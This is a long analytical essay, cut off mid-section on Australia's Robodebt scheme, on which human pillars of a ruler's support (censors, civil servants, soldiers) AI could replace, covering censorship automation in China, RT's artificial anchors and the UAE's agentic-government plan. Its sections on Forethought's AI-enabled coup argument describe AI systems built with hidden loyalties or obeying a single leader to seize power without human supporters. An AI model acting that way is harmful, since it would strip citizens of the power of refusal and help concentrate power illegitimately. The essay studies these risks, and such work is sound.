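# Which of a Ruler's Pillars of Support AI Could Replace, and in What Order

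## Why rulers have needed many people, and what replacing them would mean

A pillar of support is an organised group or institution whose work and obedience a ruler needs to rule, such as the army or the civil service. The term is used in the study of nonviolent resistance. The American political theorist Gene Sharp gave it its usual meaning, and Robert Helvey, a retired US Army colonel, made it a tool for planning campaigns. Both started from the observation that no ruler can personally collect the taxes, guard the border and arrest the crowd, so rulers depend on other people, who can stop doing this work. Artificial intelligence may come to do some of it in their place.

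Sharp's *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* traces political power to several sources that all depend on cooperation. Brian Martin's review, *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, lists six: authority, human resources, skills and knowledge, intangible factors such as ideology, material resources, and sanctions (the ability to punish). Pillars are the institutions that supply these sources. Helvey's *On Strategic Nonviolent Conflict* contrasts a monolithic model of power with a pluralistic one, and distinguishes pulling a pillar's members towards the opposition from pushing against the pillar. Pulling works on people who have consciences, relatives and grievances, and automation would remove those people from the pillar.

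Lists of pillars vary. *Pillars of Support* (Popovic, Djinovic and colleagues, 2007), a text for training activists, names the police, the military, courts and electoral commissions, civil servants, schools, religious bodies, state media and business. The groups that matter most for replacement are those that supply labour and skill: censors and propagandists, civil servants, advisers and ministers, secret and street police, soldiers, ordinary workers, and the engineers who keep the state's machines running. The soldiers often include a loyal core, a small armed group the ruler trusts to act when the rest of the forces will not.

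### What happened when security forces stopped obeying

Noncooperation is the deliberate withdrawal of work, obedience, money or skill from a ruler. The best-known statistical evidence that it matters covers only defection by the security forces. In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Stephan and Chenoweth (2008) studied 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, nearly all of which aimed to change a regime, end an occupation or secede. They counted a campaign as a success if it reached its stated goal within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones.

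Their measure of defection covers only large-scale, systematic failures by the security forces to carry out orders. It excludes routine desertion and any change of loyalty among civil servants. Among 234 campaigns that met a violent crackdown, such defections multiplied the odds of full success, relative to failure, by about 4.4. Among 94 nonviolent campaigns, the multiplier was 46.5. Among 173 violent campaigns, it was about 2, which was not statistically significant.

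The 46.5 is a ratio of odds, although the article describes it as making success forty-six times more likely. Suppose that nonviolent campaigns without defections succeed once for every two failures, a one-in-three chance if partial successes are left aside. Multiplying those odds by 46.5 raises the chance to about 96%. That is still a very large difference, but 94 cases are too few to estimate its size precisely in an analysis with three outcomes and nine explanatory variables.

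Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge that the data also cannot show that defections cause victories, because the data do not record which came first. Soldiers may well abandon a ruler who is already losing. Mass defections accompanied only about 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns. In the rest, the ruler lost without a general breakdown in the security forces, and they suggest that civilians and bureaucrats may change sides when soldiers do not, as in many of the 1989 revolutions in Europe. Even perfectly obedient troops might therefore not have saved those governments.

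Soldiers can defect without mutinying, by failing to carry out orders to repress. *Standing Idly by during the Revolution* (Gates, Dahl and Nygård, 2016) counts this shirking as defection and concludes that defection substantially raises a nonviolent campaign's chances of success.

Much of this research is now in dispute. *Civil resistance in the streetlight* (Dworschak, 2023) reran the models in Chenoweth and Stephan's book *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), which uses the same set of campaigns, and found that adding a single failed nonviolent campaign could, on average, overturn the main result. Such campaigns are easy to miss, since a peaceful movement that collapses early leaves few traces. *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* (Crabtree and Holbein, 2026) reports that the book misstated some results in its own favour, and sees no clear basis for the claim that nonviolent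 campaigns do substantially better. Chenoweth and Stephan posted corrected tables in April 2026, and their working paper from August, listed on Chenoweth's *Data Projects* page, calls the evidence "surprisingly strong". *Disaggregating Defection* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates, 2026) says there is limited and mixed evidence that peaceful campaigns win over more soldiers.

These critics mostly ask whether peaceful methods work better than violent ones, and whether they cause defection. Their criticism does less to weaken the evidence on whether a ruler can survive once his forces stop obeying. The missing campaigns, if they failed early, probably saw no mass defections, so including them would tend to strengthen the link between defection and success. A better reason for caution is that the data end in 2006. Chenoweth describes a decline in the success of civil resistance over the past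 decade, so the figures may overstate what refusal can achieve today.

### Two arguments about AI

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar start from the ruler's dependence on people in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Their argument about replacing those people is roughly this.

1. Even a dictator needs soldiers to apply force, civil servants to govern and a workforce to produce. Power is therefore spread among many people who can withhold it.
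2. AI that surpasses top human experts, together with robots that can do physical work, would make it technically feasible to replace those people.
3. A leader must earn a person's allegiance and keep it. Designers could build AI systems that obey one leader from the start.
4. A leader with such systems, above all in the armed forces, could seize power without human supporters. Control of part of the forces might suffice, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the others from intervening.
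5. Strikes and civil disobedience might then fail, because machines would do the strikers' work. The new ruler could go on to replace even the allies who had helped.

The conclusion depends on AI far more capable than that of April 2025, and on governments and armies deploying it. Forethought expects pressure to make AI follow the law and does not assume it will serve leaders by default, but worries that designers will leave conflicts between the two unresolved. In one scenario, an army under pressure from a rival power buys robots that must obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which comes first. Other routes to a coup require less open replacement of people. Someone could build hidden loyalties into AI systems, or a few people could keep the most powerful systems to themselves.

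The fifth step looks harder than the fourth. A coup needs a limited force for a short time, while breaking a general strike means replacing labour across a whole economy, much of it physical. Forethought cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost about $18 an hour to run, which mass production could bring below $1, but concedes that matching people at all tasks would take significant technical progress. A leader might therefore be able to seize the capital with machines some years before machines could keep the economy running through a general strike.

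*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power in a similar way without anyone plotting to take it. The paper starts from the claim that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People steer them openly, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The less visible reason is that these systems need human labour and thought to work, so neglecting people harms the systems themselves. Payments for labour have made up around 60% of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%.

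If AI does the work more cheaply, both kinds of influence weaken. Firms that keep people in charge lose ground to firms that do not, and wages shrink as a share of income. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens, as is often said of states that depend on oil. These losses reinforce each other, because companies that gain from automation can spend money to influence law and public opinion, which makes further automation easier. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder outcome, in which people stay comfortable while their share of economic power dwindles, from a worse one, in which they cannot meet their basic needs.

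Past states have treated people terribly even while depending on their labour. *Gradual Disempowerment* replies that this dependence still limited how bad conditions could get, because systems that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. That limit is weak protection for anyone living under such a system, but the argument holds as long as removing it would make matters worse.

The coup Forethought describes is a deliberate seizure of power that could be over quickly. Gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone seeking power, and could unfold through thousands of separate decisions, each sensible for the firm or ministry that makes it. Rules against AI that obeys one leader, and buying AI from several suppliers, would obstruct a coup but do much less about a slow loss of bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each AI system do what its designers intend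 would not be enough to prevent that loss either.

The two arguments also differ in whose replacement matters most, which is soldiers and police for a coup, and workers and taxpayers for gradual disempowerment. The two processes could combine. A country might automate its offices and factories for ordinary commercial reasons, and a later ruler might then find that few people could still hurt the regime by refusing to cooperate.

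### What AI agents can do in late 2026

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. As of December 2026, agents work alone or in large teams and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies, do a growing share of the research there, and have solved famous open problems in mathematics. They are still more reliable at some tasks than others, and methods for making them behave as intended, and for catching them when they don't, remain imperfect. For much desk work, the technical obstacle to replacing people is already low or falling. AI is further from replacing people in work that requires physical presence.

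### Watching subordinates or replacing them

A ruler can use AI to guard against disloyalty without dismissing anyone. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) summarises an article that Gunitsky, a political scientist, wrote with the security technologist Bruce Schneier. They argue that AI offers two ways out of the loyalty–competence trade-off, in which the subordinates most able to do a job well are also the most able to overthrow the ruler. Because of this trade-off, dictators have tended to appoint loyal mediocrities and so govern badly.

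A ruler can use AI to monitor the people who still do the work. Software can flag a change in an official's spending or meetings without help from informants, who have interests of their own. A ruler can also use AI for substitution, in which machines do a group's work and the ruler no longer needs the people who did it.

Monitoring and substitution affect refusal differently. A ruler who only monitors officials still depends on them, so if every official in a ministry stopped work on the same morning, the ministry would stop, however good the surveillance. But monitoring makes such a stoppage harder to organise, since a ruler who can identify the first ten organisers may be able to stop them before a thousand others join. With substitution, the work may continue even if officials refuse to do it. A ruler can also use monitoring to prepare for substitution, because detailed records of how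 officials do their jobs are useful for automating those jobs.

Gunitsky doubts that replacing people with AI would end a ruler's dependence on people. He argues that, for the foreseeable future, AI systems will need engineers to build, maintain and retrain them, and that the ruler cannot easily judge these engineers' work. He and Schneier call the engineers digital praetorians, after the Roman guards who eventually sold the throne. Gunitsky also mentions a prominent AI researcher who expects the systems to become fully autonomous soon. If that researcher is right, Gunitsky's objection is much weaker.

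### The refusal test

For any group on which a ruler depends, three questions help to separate impressive automation from a real change in power:

1. Can AI do the group's tasks, at a quality the ruler can live with?
2. Would the function still go on if every person now working in it refused? This is the refusal test.
3. If that group can no longer stop the function, who can?

Suppose a tax office has 1,000 clerks who send out a million tax demands a year. The government hands the preparation of the demands to AI agents and dismisses 900 clerks. The law still requires an official to approve each demand, so the remaining 100 clerks approve 10,000 each, or about 45 per working day. By headcount, the office is 90% automated. But the ruler has gained nothing so far on the refusal test, because if all 100 clerks stopped approving demands, none would go out, just as none would have gone out if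 all 1,000 had stopped before.

Partial refusal, however, becomes less effective. If 300 of the original 1,000 clerks had gone on strike, the others would have had to do over 40% more slow, skilled work to keep up, and revenue would probably have fallen. If 30 of the 100 approvers strike, the other 70 can keep up by reading less carefully and approving about 65 demands a day instead of 45. A strike now needs nearly all the approvers to join. A hundred people may find that easier to organise than a thousand would, but they are also easier for a ruler to choose, pay and watch.

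Whether a ruler can dismiss the remaining 100 clerks depends on why they are still there. If agents could approve the demands and only the law prevents it, a ruler who controls the legislature can change the law and dismiss the clerks. If the clerks settle disputed cases that the agents handle badly, changing the law would not make them replaceable, because their approval is the necessary task that is hardest to replace.

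Replacing the last 100 would still leave other people able to stop the office. Engineers could let the system fail, or an outside supplier could cut off the AI model, and there would be no trained clerks to take over in the meantime. Taxpayers could also ignore the demands. Somebody would then have to go to their homes and businesses and seize property. This is last-mile enforcement, the physical steps that turn information into coercion. If bailiffs do this work, they can still deny the ruler the money by refusing, even when the tax office has no human staff.

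## Censors and propagandists: China's censorship system and Russia's artificial news anchors

Censors and propagandists work with text, images and video, and a censor can remove a post without leaving a desk, so their work is some of the easiest for a ruler to hand over to software. China has the best-documented workforce of this kind, and companies there have been automating parts of the work since the early 2000s.

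### Who censors and who posts

Chinese officials decide what is forbidden, but private companies do most of the deleting. In *Service-Level Censorship*, Batke and Edelson explain how the state gets them to do it. The state can hold a platform liable for illegal content even if the company did not know the content was illegal. It also gives companies no complete list of banned words, so no company can defend itself by pointing to a gap in the list. Each company writes its own list and has reason to delete too much when in doubt.

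Censorship in China takes a lot of people. ByteDance, which owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin, has more than 100,000 employees, and about a fifth of them are content moderators, according to *Survival Comes First* (Wang, 2025), an interview with a moderator under the pseudonym Chen Lijia. That would be some 20,000 people, though they also remove pornography, gambling and unauthorised advertising. Between 2015 and 2022, companies posted more than 1.7 million advertisements for censorship jobs. The number of jobs is probably lower, since a company may advertise the same one repeatedly.

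The work has low status. In 100 job advertisements from 2025, the most common salary was 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month (about $420 to $840), according to *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025). China Books Review's *Censors Life* (2026) reports that the social network Weibo based its censors in Tianjin, where rents were low and it could hire graduates from nearby universities cheaply. A first-line reviewer inspects more than 10,000 items a day, which leaves less than three seconds for each in an eight-hour shift. Some moderators also compile reports on what users are saying, as one of them describes in Global Voices' *Confessions from a Chinese censorship worker* (2023).

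A separate workforce writes posts while posing as ordinary citizens. Academics used to estimate its size at 250,000 to 300,000 people, and journalists at 500,000 to 2 million. Both groups mostly believed that these commentators argued with the government's critics. The commentators were rumoured to earn half a yuan per post, which gave them the nickname "50c party". King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, checked these beliefs against leaked emails from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in Jiangxi province.

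The emails, from 2013 and 2014, contained 43,757 posts. Government offices, including the tax bureau and the district court, had produced 99.3% of them. King and colleagues found no evidence that the writers were paid per post and strong evidence that they were people, not bots. About 80% of the posts were cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans and praise for martyrs. In a random sample of 200, none argued with a critic. The researchers extrapolated from Zhanggong to the whole country and estimated that the government fabricates about 448 million posts a year.

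The office could also work quickly. At 5.30 p.m. on the day of a riot in Shanshan, in the western region of Xinjiang, it circulated an email about the riot. By 8 p.m. it had told its superiors that it had created hundreds of posts on subjects such as local economic development.

### Which steps machines now do

Censorship of a new subject often starts with an order. In August 2023, for example, authorities told platforms to remove the songs, videos, hashtags and merchandise of a band called Slap, but to leave up anything that criticised the band. Most guidance is much vaguer and has to be turned into keywords and rules, and company staff, not software, still do most of that work.

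Software then scans the posts. Older filters look for banned words and combinations of words. At Chen's company, "concentration camp" is allowed by itself but not next to "Xinjiang". Users evaded such filters with homophones, but by 2021 Baidu and Tencent had begun checking for those too. A language model can also judge what a passage means. In 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked set of 133,000 examples for a language model to evaluate. The instructions covered all political satire, including historical analogies that make a point about current leaders, which a list of keywords would mostly miss.

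According to *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026), AI does the first scan and human reviewers make the final decision, especially in ambiguous cases. Baidu sells one such system, which sorts material into high-risk and standard queues and leaves satire and coded language to reviewers. Chen's company normally publishes first and reviews later. Around 4 June, the anniversary of the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, it reviews before publishing, and moderators work overtime.

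The reviewers also improve the software, which helps to automate their own jobs. When Chen notices a new code word he reports it, and from then on the filter blocks it automatically. Ryan and colleagues found that employers often advertise for reviewers to help "optimise" the system by giving structured feedback on its mistakes. Moderators' pay is at the lower end for white-collar work.

The state has also automated some of its checks on the companies. In 2020 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, commissioned a system that would post illegal material on commercial platforms to test how they responded. Such monitoring leaves the state as dependent as before on the companies' censors.

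Writing posts is the easiest step to automate. Suppose that a post takes 100 tokens, the word fragments by which AI companies charge, and that a cheap model costs $1 per million tokens. All 448 million posts would then cost about $45,000 a year. Running enough believable accounts to publish them would cost more. Margaret Roberts, one of the three researchers who estimated the number of posts, thinks such posting has already largely moved away from manual work. She says so in Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, an interview with her and her co-author Jennifer Pan. By mid-2024, eleven major Chinese state media outlets had also set up AI content studios or helped to build models, according to the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence*.

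None of this shows that the censorship workforce is shrinking. An analysis of the advertisements from 2015 to 2022 found no evidence that better technology had much effect on recruitment, though most of that period came before capable language models. Ryan and colleagues expect further advances to reduce the need for reviewers, but AI also gives censors more work. People's Daily's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that one campaign against abuses such as AI-made false information and impersonation removed more than 5.61 million items. Pan says it is unknown whether AI will make sorting content cheaper overall, since it also produces much more to sort.

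### Anchors who cannot walk out

Russia has gone further in replacing the propagandists whom the audience sees. In an interview translated in Meduza's *At the Margaritas of madness* (2024), Margarita Simonyan, editor-in-chief of the state broadcaster RT, said that many of its anchors were artificial, with invented faces and voices. She said they need no salary, insurance or pep talks, they don't phone in the middle of the night crying that they are fed up, and the police won't raid their homes. She had earlier said that artificial presenters made up a "significant proportion" of the total, but Techdirt's *Editor-in-Chief of RT, Russia's Main Propaganda Network, Says Many of Its Presenters* (2024) left open whether this was true. The state news agency Sputnik has aired lectures by an AI version of the philosopher Alexander Dugin, according to 404 Media's *Russian State TV Launches AI-Generated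 News Satire Show*.

Simonyan's reasons are mostly about money and trouble with staff. Gunitsky adds a political reason, that an artificial anchor will not protest on air as Marina Ovsyannikova did in March 2022. Shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, she ran onto the set of a live news programme on Channel One, the main state channel, with an anti-war sign.

Ovsyannikova, however, was an editor. The presenter in front of her kept reading until the channel cut to other footage. An artificial presenter would not have prevented her protest if the programme still came from a live studio with staff around it. To rule out another such protest, Channel One would have to generate the whole broadcast without a studio.

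Unlike a strike, Ovsyannikova's protest needed only one person with access to a live camera. A strike by presenters would need many of them to join, and state television could look for substitutes. Ovsyannikova embarrassed the channel for a few seconds, and the news continued. Artificial anchors help a ruler somewhat by reducing the number of people who can embarrass the state this way, but presenters already had little power to stop the news.

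The artificial anchors also need people to run them. Simonyan said that RT first used Western AI and then developed its own, which she does not understand but her IT team finds easy. RT has also used AI to produce English versions of Vladimir Putin's speeches in his own voice. Asked whether Putin had approved the project, Simonyan said she had not briefed him on it. Staff who can produce these versions could also make him appear to say something he never said, without using a studio.

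### Producing propaganda and being believed

The best evidence on production comes from DCWeekly, a propaganda site with ties to Russia that adopted a language model in September 2023. In *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues compared the site's articles from before and after the change. With the model, the site published more disinformation on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones. A before-and-after comparison of one site cannot rule out that something else changed at the same time, but the results suggest that propagandists can use AI to publish more without a loss of quality that readers would notice.

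AI may write better propaganda than people do. In the interview with Truex, Roberts says there is a lot of evidence that AI is very persuasive, perhaps more so than human writers. She wonders whether audiences will learn to discount AI writing as they get used to it.

How much a chatbot can persuade people also depends on how often they discuss the relevant subject with it. Suppose a government had a chatbot argue for an economic policy whenever the subject came up, without disclosing that it was trying to persuade. The chatbot would have few chances to do so, because people seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot unless someone asks them to.

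Most propaganda has the same problem, because people can scroll past it or switch it off. Pan doubts that the effects found in persuasion experiments will carry over to ordinary life, where people have limited attention and hear from many sources. In an election, for instance, all the parties would be using the same tools. Her point about competition applies less to a dictatorship, where censors can remove competing messages, so the success of a ruler's propaganda may depend more on censorship than on how well it is written.

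If King and colleagues are right, many Chinese propaganda posts are meant to distract people from events that might lead them to protest, rather than to change their minds. Experiments that measure changes of opinion are therefore a poor test of whether the posts work. Distraction requires a large volume of harmless material at the right moment, which language models can supply within minutes.

It is unclear whether the public still pays attention. Pan notes that people commenting on social media posts increasingly ask whether AI made the posts. Automated propaganda and censorship have also not stopped people from protesting over unpaid wages and seized land. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) cites monitoring data in which incidents of dissent in China have continued to rise, though there might have been more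 without the technology.

### Does repression spoil the data?

Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University, argues in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that repression undermines the AI meant to enforce it. Yang calls this the authoritarian data problem.

1. Censorship software learns from examples of acceptable and unacceptable posts.
2. People who fear punishment avoid forbidden subjects or write about them in code.
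3. The software therefore sees few clear examples of dissent and becomes worse at recognising it.
4. In a crisis people suddenly say what they think, and the software faces posts unlike those it has learned from, at the moment when the ruler needs it most.

Yang tested this with an AI experiment and a dataset on censorship in China. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?*, the AI became less accurate as earlier censorship and repression increased, and the drop was larger in times of crisis. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023) reports that when Yang tried to fix this, adding much more data from the censored internet barely improved accuracy, but adding posts on similar subjects by Chinese-language Twitter users improved it significantly. Law thinks this remedy has limits, because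 people inside China use slang and allusions that rarely appear on Western platforms.

Language models have since weakened the argument at steps 1 and 3. Their training text comes from many countries and includes a lot of text that China hasn't censored, so they have something like Yang's remedy from the start. A censor can also give them a new rule in one sentence, as the leaked instructions on satire seem to do, whereas older software needed many labelled examples.

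Batke and Edelson consider it safe to say that censorship no longer holds back the quality of Chinese models, and ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) describes the models as competitive on the world market. Their general quality is only indirect evidence, since a model can write excellent code and still miss a political joke. The chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek provides stronger evidence, because it sometimes answers a question on a sensitive topic and deletes the answer seconds later. The model can discuss the forbidden subject, and the filter on top of it can detect that subject.

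The filter can be clumsy, though. Pan was asking DeepSeek about a visit to the Great Wall when Mao Zedong came up, and DeepSeek erased the whole conversation. A censor can tolerate many mistaken deletions, but falsely accusing someone of dissent is a serious matter for the police.

Part of Yang's problem remains. Amed and Knockel (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLM*, warn that models trained on censored text are more likely to side with the state, which might make them worse at understanding its critics. Models are also weaker in languages with little training text. Those tested for Lopez and Ottinger (2026), in *The Role of AI in Enforcing China's Ethnic Unity Law*, would still write hate speech in Kazakh and Mongolian. Protesters can also invent new tactics. In 2022 people demonstrated against pandemic restrictions with blank sheets of paper, which contained no words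 for a text filter to detect.

Current models probably avoid most of the problem with Mandarin posts on subjects that have been off limits for years. It is less clear how they would perform in a crisis, and testing this would require repeating Yang's experiment with a 2026 model. But even a model that understood Chinese perfectly could not learn from old posts what the authorities had decided about that morning's events.

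### Who decides what is forbidden this week

At a military parade in Beijing in September 2025, live microphones caught Xi Jinping and Putin discussing organ transplants and the possibility of living to 150. The authorities asked media to withdraw the video. Discussion of "150 years old" and related topics surged on Chinese platforms, and then censors suppressed it. Before that day nobody had a reason to set a filter to block remarks about living to 150, so somebody had to decide to forbid the subject.

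Political priorities also shift without any such accident. In late 2025 the CAC began a campaign against pessimism, and the authorities temporarily removed a popular education influencer from social media, according to Index on Censorship's *China is punishing online influencers for spreading doom and gloom* (2025). Gloomy posts about the economy meant much the same as before, but officials had become less willing to tolerate them.

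These decisions matter for the refusal test. Suppose a platform gets 100 million posts a day, its software cannot confidently classify 1% of them, and 100 reviewers check 10,000 each. If all 100 reviewers stop work, the company can block the million posts they would have checked. The ruler loses almost nothing, because the other 99% of posts appear as usual.

The company would lose more, because it would annoy its users. Blake Miller, a social scientist who studied censored posts and Weibo's internal chat logs, found that platforms sometimes disobey censorship directives to keep users engaged. A strike would also do more damage the longer it lasted, because nobody would report new code words to improve the filter. But a ruler could get through a week of protests with software alone.

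A single reviewer already achieves very little by refusing to delete posts. Chen felt guilty about deleting posts on the Zhengzhou floods and the Covid epidemic in 2021 and wanted to quit, but he kept working because, as friends told him, someone else would have deleted them anyway.

The officials who set the rules and the managers who interpret them are harder to replace than the reviewers. If they all refused to work, the software would keep enforcing the existing rules while a new scandal spread. But there are far fewer of them, and a ruler can pick them for loyalty. In an emergency, he or an aide could also enter a new rule, provided that engineers kept the system running and the model's developer had not trained it to refuse. An AI agent could watch for sudden surges of discussion and draft a censorship order. It would still have to guess whether the leadership would rather suppress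 a story or let a local official take the blame, and even experienced censors get little guidance on that question.

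## Civil servants: the United Arab Emirates' plan to run half its government on AI agents

Civil servants assess taxes, pay benefits, issue permits and draft the rules that other officials apply. The most ambitious announced plan to give such work to AI comes from the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a federation of seven monarchies on the Persian Gulf. On 23 April 2026 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, set a target of moving half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years. He said AI could already run a series of actions "without human intervention", according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. He added that the government would assess ministers on how quickly and how well they adopted AI.

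The government spent most of the first seven months preparing. In May it launched four agents, and in June it gave 50 federal bodies 90 days to choose and design one agent-run service each. By September it had trained staff and surveyed its services in a first phase, and the use of agents was to come in the second (TAG 91.1, *Sheikh Mansour reviews second phase of Agentic AI project*). On 25 November the cabinet approved a strategy and a shared platform, FedAI, on which ministries can build and run agents. Two days later the government announced the platform's first 17 partners (Gokulan, 2026, *UAE's next AI leap*). They include Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud, so the programme will depend partly on foreign suppliers.

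### Half of what?

The target covers only the federal government, not the large separate administrations of Dubai and Abu Dhabi. The definition of the 50% has also changed. In April it applied to "sectors, services and operations". A later cabinet decision made it "at least 50 per cent" of services and operations, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. By August the target also covered tasks, according to ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026).

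These could be very different quantities. If a ministry offers ten services and two of them receive 80% of all applications, moving those two to agents converts 20% of its services but 80% of its applications. The criteria for choosing what to convert first include high volume, clearly documented procedures and up-to-date data, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE launches 90-day agentic AI sprint across 50 federal entities*. Those criteria favour routine work, so the first half will probably be much easier to convert than the second.

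It is also unclear what counts as converted. Each minister heads a team that sets its own targets and indicators, and the government will judge ministers on their progress, so they have a reason to count generously. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at Reem Finance, thinks 50% is achievable if it means services that are "AI-assisted or AI-enabled", but says problems of trust and accountability still constrain fully autonomous decisions in complex areas. If a clerk reads an AI summary before approving each application, the service is AI-assisted, but the clerk can still stop it. The government could therefore meet its target while depending on its clerks as much as before.

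The project's principle is "human leads, AI enables", and The Week's *Human-centric AI* (2026) reports that officials will exercise judgement over "consequential matters" while agents execute and coordinate. This is hard to reconcile with April's aim of "autonomous execution and decision-making", unless the government considers many of its decisions inconsequential. Participants in the August workshop discussed frameworks for classifying tasks. These may matter more than the 50% figure, because whoever classifies a task may also decide whether an official can block it.

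*UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026) describes another form of human control, an "Agent Control Tower" that AI systems and human reviewers will audit continuously. But if an auditor stops work, the agent may carry on unchecked, whereas a decision that needs someone's approval has to wait for it.

### What is running so far

The four agents launched in May deal with procurement, tax audits, customer service and technical support. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* describes them mostly as helping existing staff. The procurement agent supports procurement teams, and the customer service agent finds information for staff who answer the public. The technical support agent goes somewhat further by managing IT services as well as assisting technicians. The descriptions don't mention any agent awarding a contract or issuing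 a tax demand by itself.

The 90-day exercise may have added more, but its last stage was planning the implementation, so a ministry could finish with a plan and no working agent. Mira, an assistant that will let people request services in ordinary language, is due to start in March 2027. Al Bayan's *محمد بن راشد* (2026) reports that the prime minister has told all federal bodies to connect their services to it. Mira will save people from searching for the right form or website, but an official may still have to process the request.

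The state oil company, ADNOC, seems to be ahead of the ministries. Its chief executive told the May retreat that more than 115 agents worked in functions such as finance, procurement and auditing, and that its employees had built job-specific agents, of which 3,000 were active. Those numbers show widespread use, but not how much work the agents finish without approval.

If every federal employee walked out tomorrow, these agents very probably couldn't keep a ministry open. The UAE may well change that before its April 2028 deadline, since the technology is improving quickly and the government has unusual freedom to rewrite procedures. But Manish Ranjan, an analyst at the research firm IDC, told Computer Weekly that redesigning workflows and policies is the hardest part and takes years in a federal government.

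### Training 80,000 people

The government plans to train more than 80,000 federal employees to use AI agents in their daily work, with help from nine technology companies, according to Ata (2026), in *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI*. It has not announced that it will dismiss them. This suggests that the government expects to need people during the transition, but it is little evidence of whether they will be needed afterwards.

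Headcount is a poor measure of how much a ruler depends on his officials, because he may keep some he doesn't need as a reward for loyalty. A better sign that AI has replaced them would be a service that keeps running through a long public holiday with nobody approving its decisions. The Ministry of Cabinet Affairs and the Presidential Court each aim to convert 75% of their work to AI agents, and both offer awards to employees who build effective ones, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE government bodies target 75% AI agent deployment*. Staff who learn to build agents have to describe how their own jobs work, much as Chinese content reviewers improve the filters that may replace them.

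### Five kinds of administrative work

Some administrative tasks are much easier for AI to take over than others. Processing simple claims is the easiest and often needs no AI. Since 2017, German law has allowed tax offices to issue some assessments fully automatically, and these could continue for a while if the clerks refused to work. Claims with missing documents or long letters need something closer to a language model, and governments have been more cautious with those. In late 2025 the US tax agency, the IRS, began using agents from the software company Salesforce for work such as summarising cases, but the agents had no authority to make final decisions or pay out money. If IRS staff refused to work, those cases would stop, but partly because of this restriction, which the agency could lift.

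Inspectors do both desk work and site visits. The UAE's AI tax agent checks data, and by 2022 French tax officials had used AI on aerial photographs to find about 20,000 undeclared swimming pools. Checks like these could continue without inspectors, but somebody still has to open a shipping container or walk through a restaurant kitchen. A government can survive for months without kitchen inspections, but customs officers have more power, because goods and revenue are held up at the port as soon as the officers stop working.

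Governments most often insist on a human decision in contested cases. Since January 2026 Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, has used private companies with AI tools to review requests for certain treatments in six states. A licensed clinician has to make any decision to refuse payment. If all the clinicians stopped work, the software could still approve requests, but nobody could lawfully refuse one. That would hurt a government trying to save money, though it might help patients waiting for treatment. This kind of protection against replacement depends more on the rule than on any weakness of the AI, since current models can already write a plausible decision with reasons.

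AI can also do much of the policy drafting. In July 2025 the Washington Post reported that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team that Elon Musk had led, had built an AI tool to find federal regulations to abolish. The US housing department had used it to make decisions on more than 1,000 sections of regulation in under two weeks, though an employee said it had misread the law in several places. The UAE also wants agents to help with policy and foresight, and aims to make complex decisions ten times faster, according to Aletihad (2026). Officials who refuse to draft a policy can therefore delay a ruler less than before. They can still withhold their knowledge of how the policy would work in practice, some of which nobody has written down.

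Computers have moved most government money for decades, but people decide who may give the computers instructions. Officials in Berlin used a similar power in 1920 when they refused to pay the leaders of a coup. In January 2025 David Lebryk, the most senior career official at the US Treasury, refused to give DOGE access to the system that makes most federal payments, worth over $5 trillion a year. The administration put him on leave, he retired, and DOGE got access within days. The payments never depended on Lebryk's daily work, so his refusal did little to hinder the administration. If the engineers who maintain the system had refused together, the problem would have been much more serious, because few other people understand it.

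### Robodebt: what happened when Australia removed the checks

Between 2015 and 2019 Australia automated part of its search for people who had received too much in welfare benefits. Critics called the scheme Robodebt. It used simple arithmetic and no AI:

1. The system took a person's annual income from tax records.
2. It divided that income by 26 to get an average for each fortnight.
3. It compared the average with what the person had reported while claiming benefits.
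4. If the average was higher and the person could not disprove it, the government demanded money back.

This fails for anyone whose income varies. A student might earn A$26,000 in six months, then claim benefits for six months with no income. The system would average the earnings to A$1,000 a fortnight across the whole year and count A$13,000 as income the student had hidden while on benefits.

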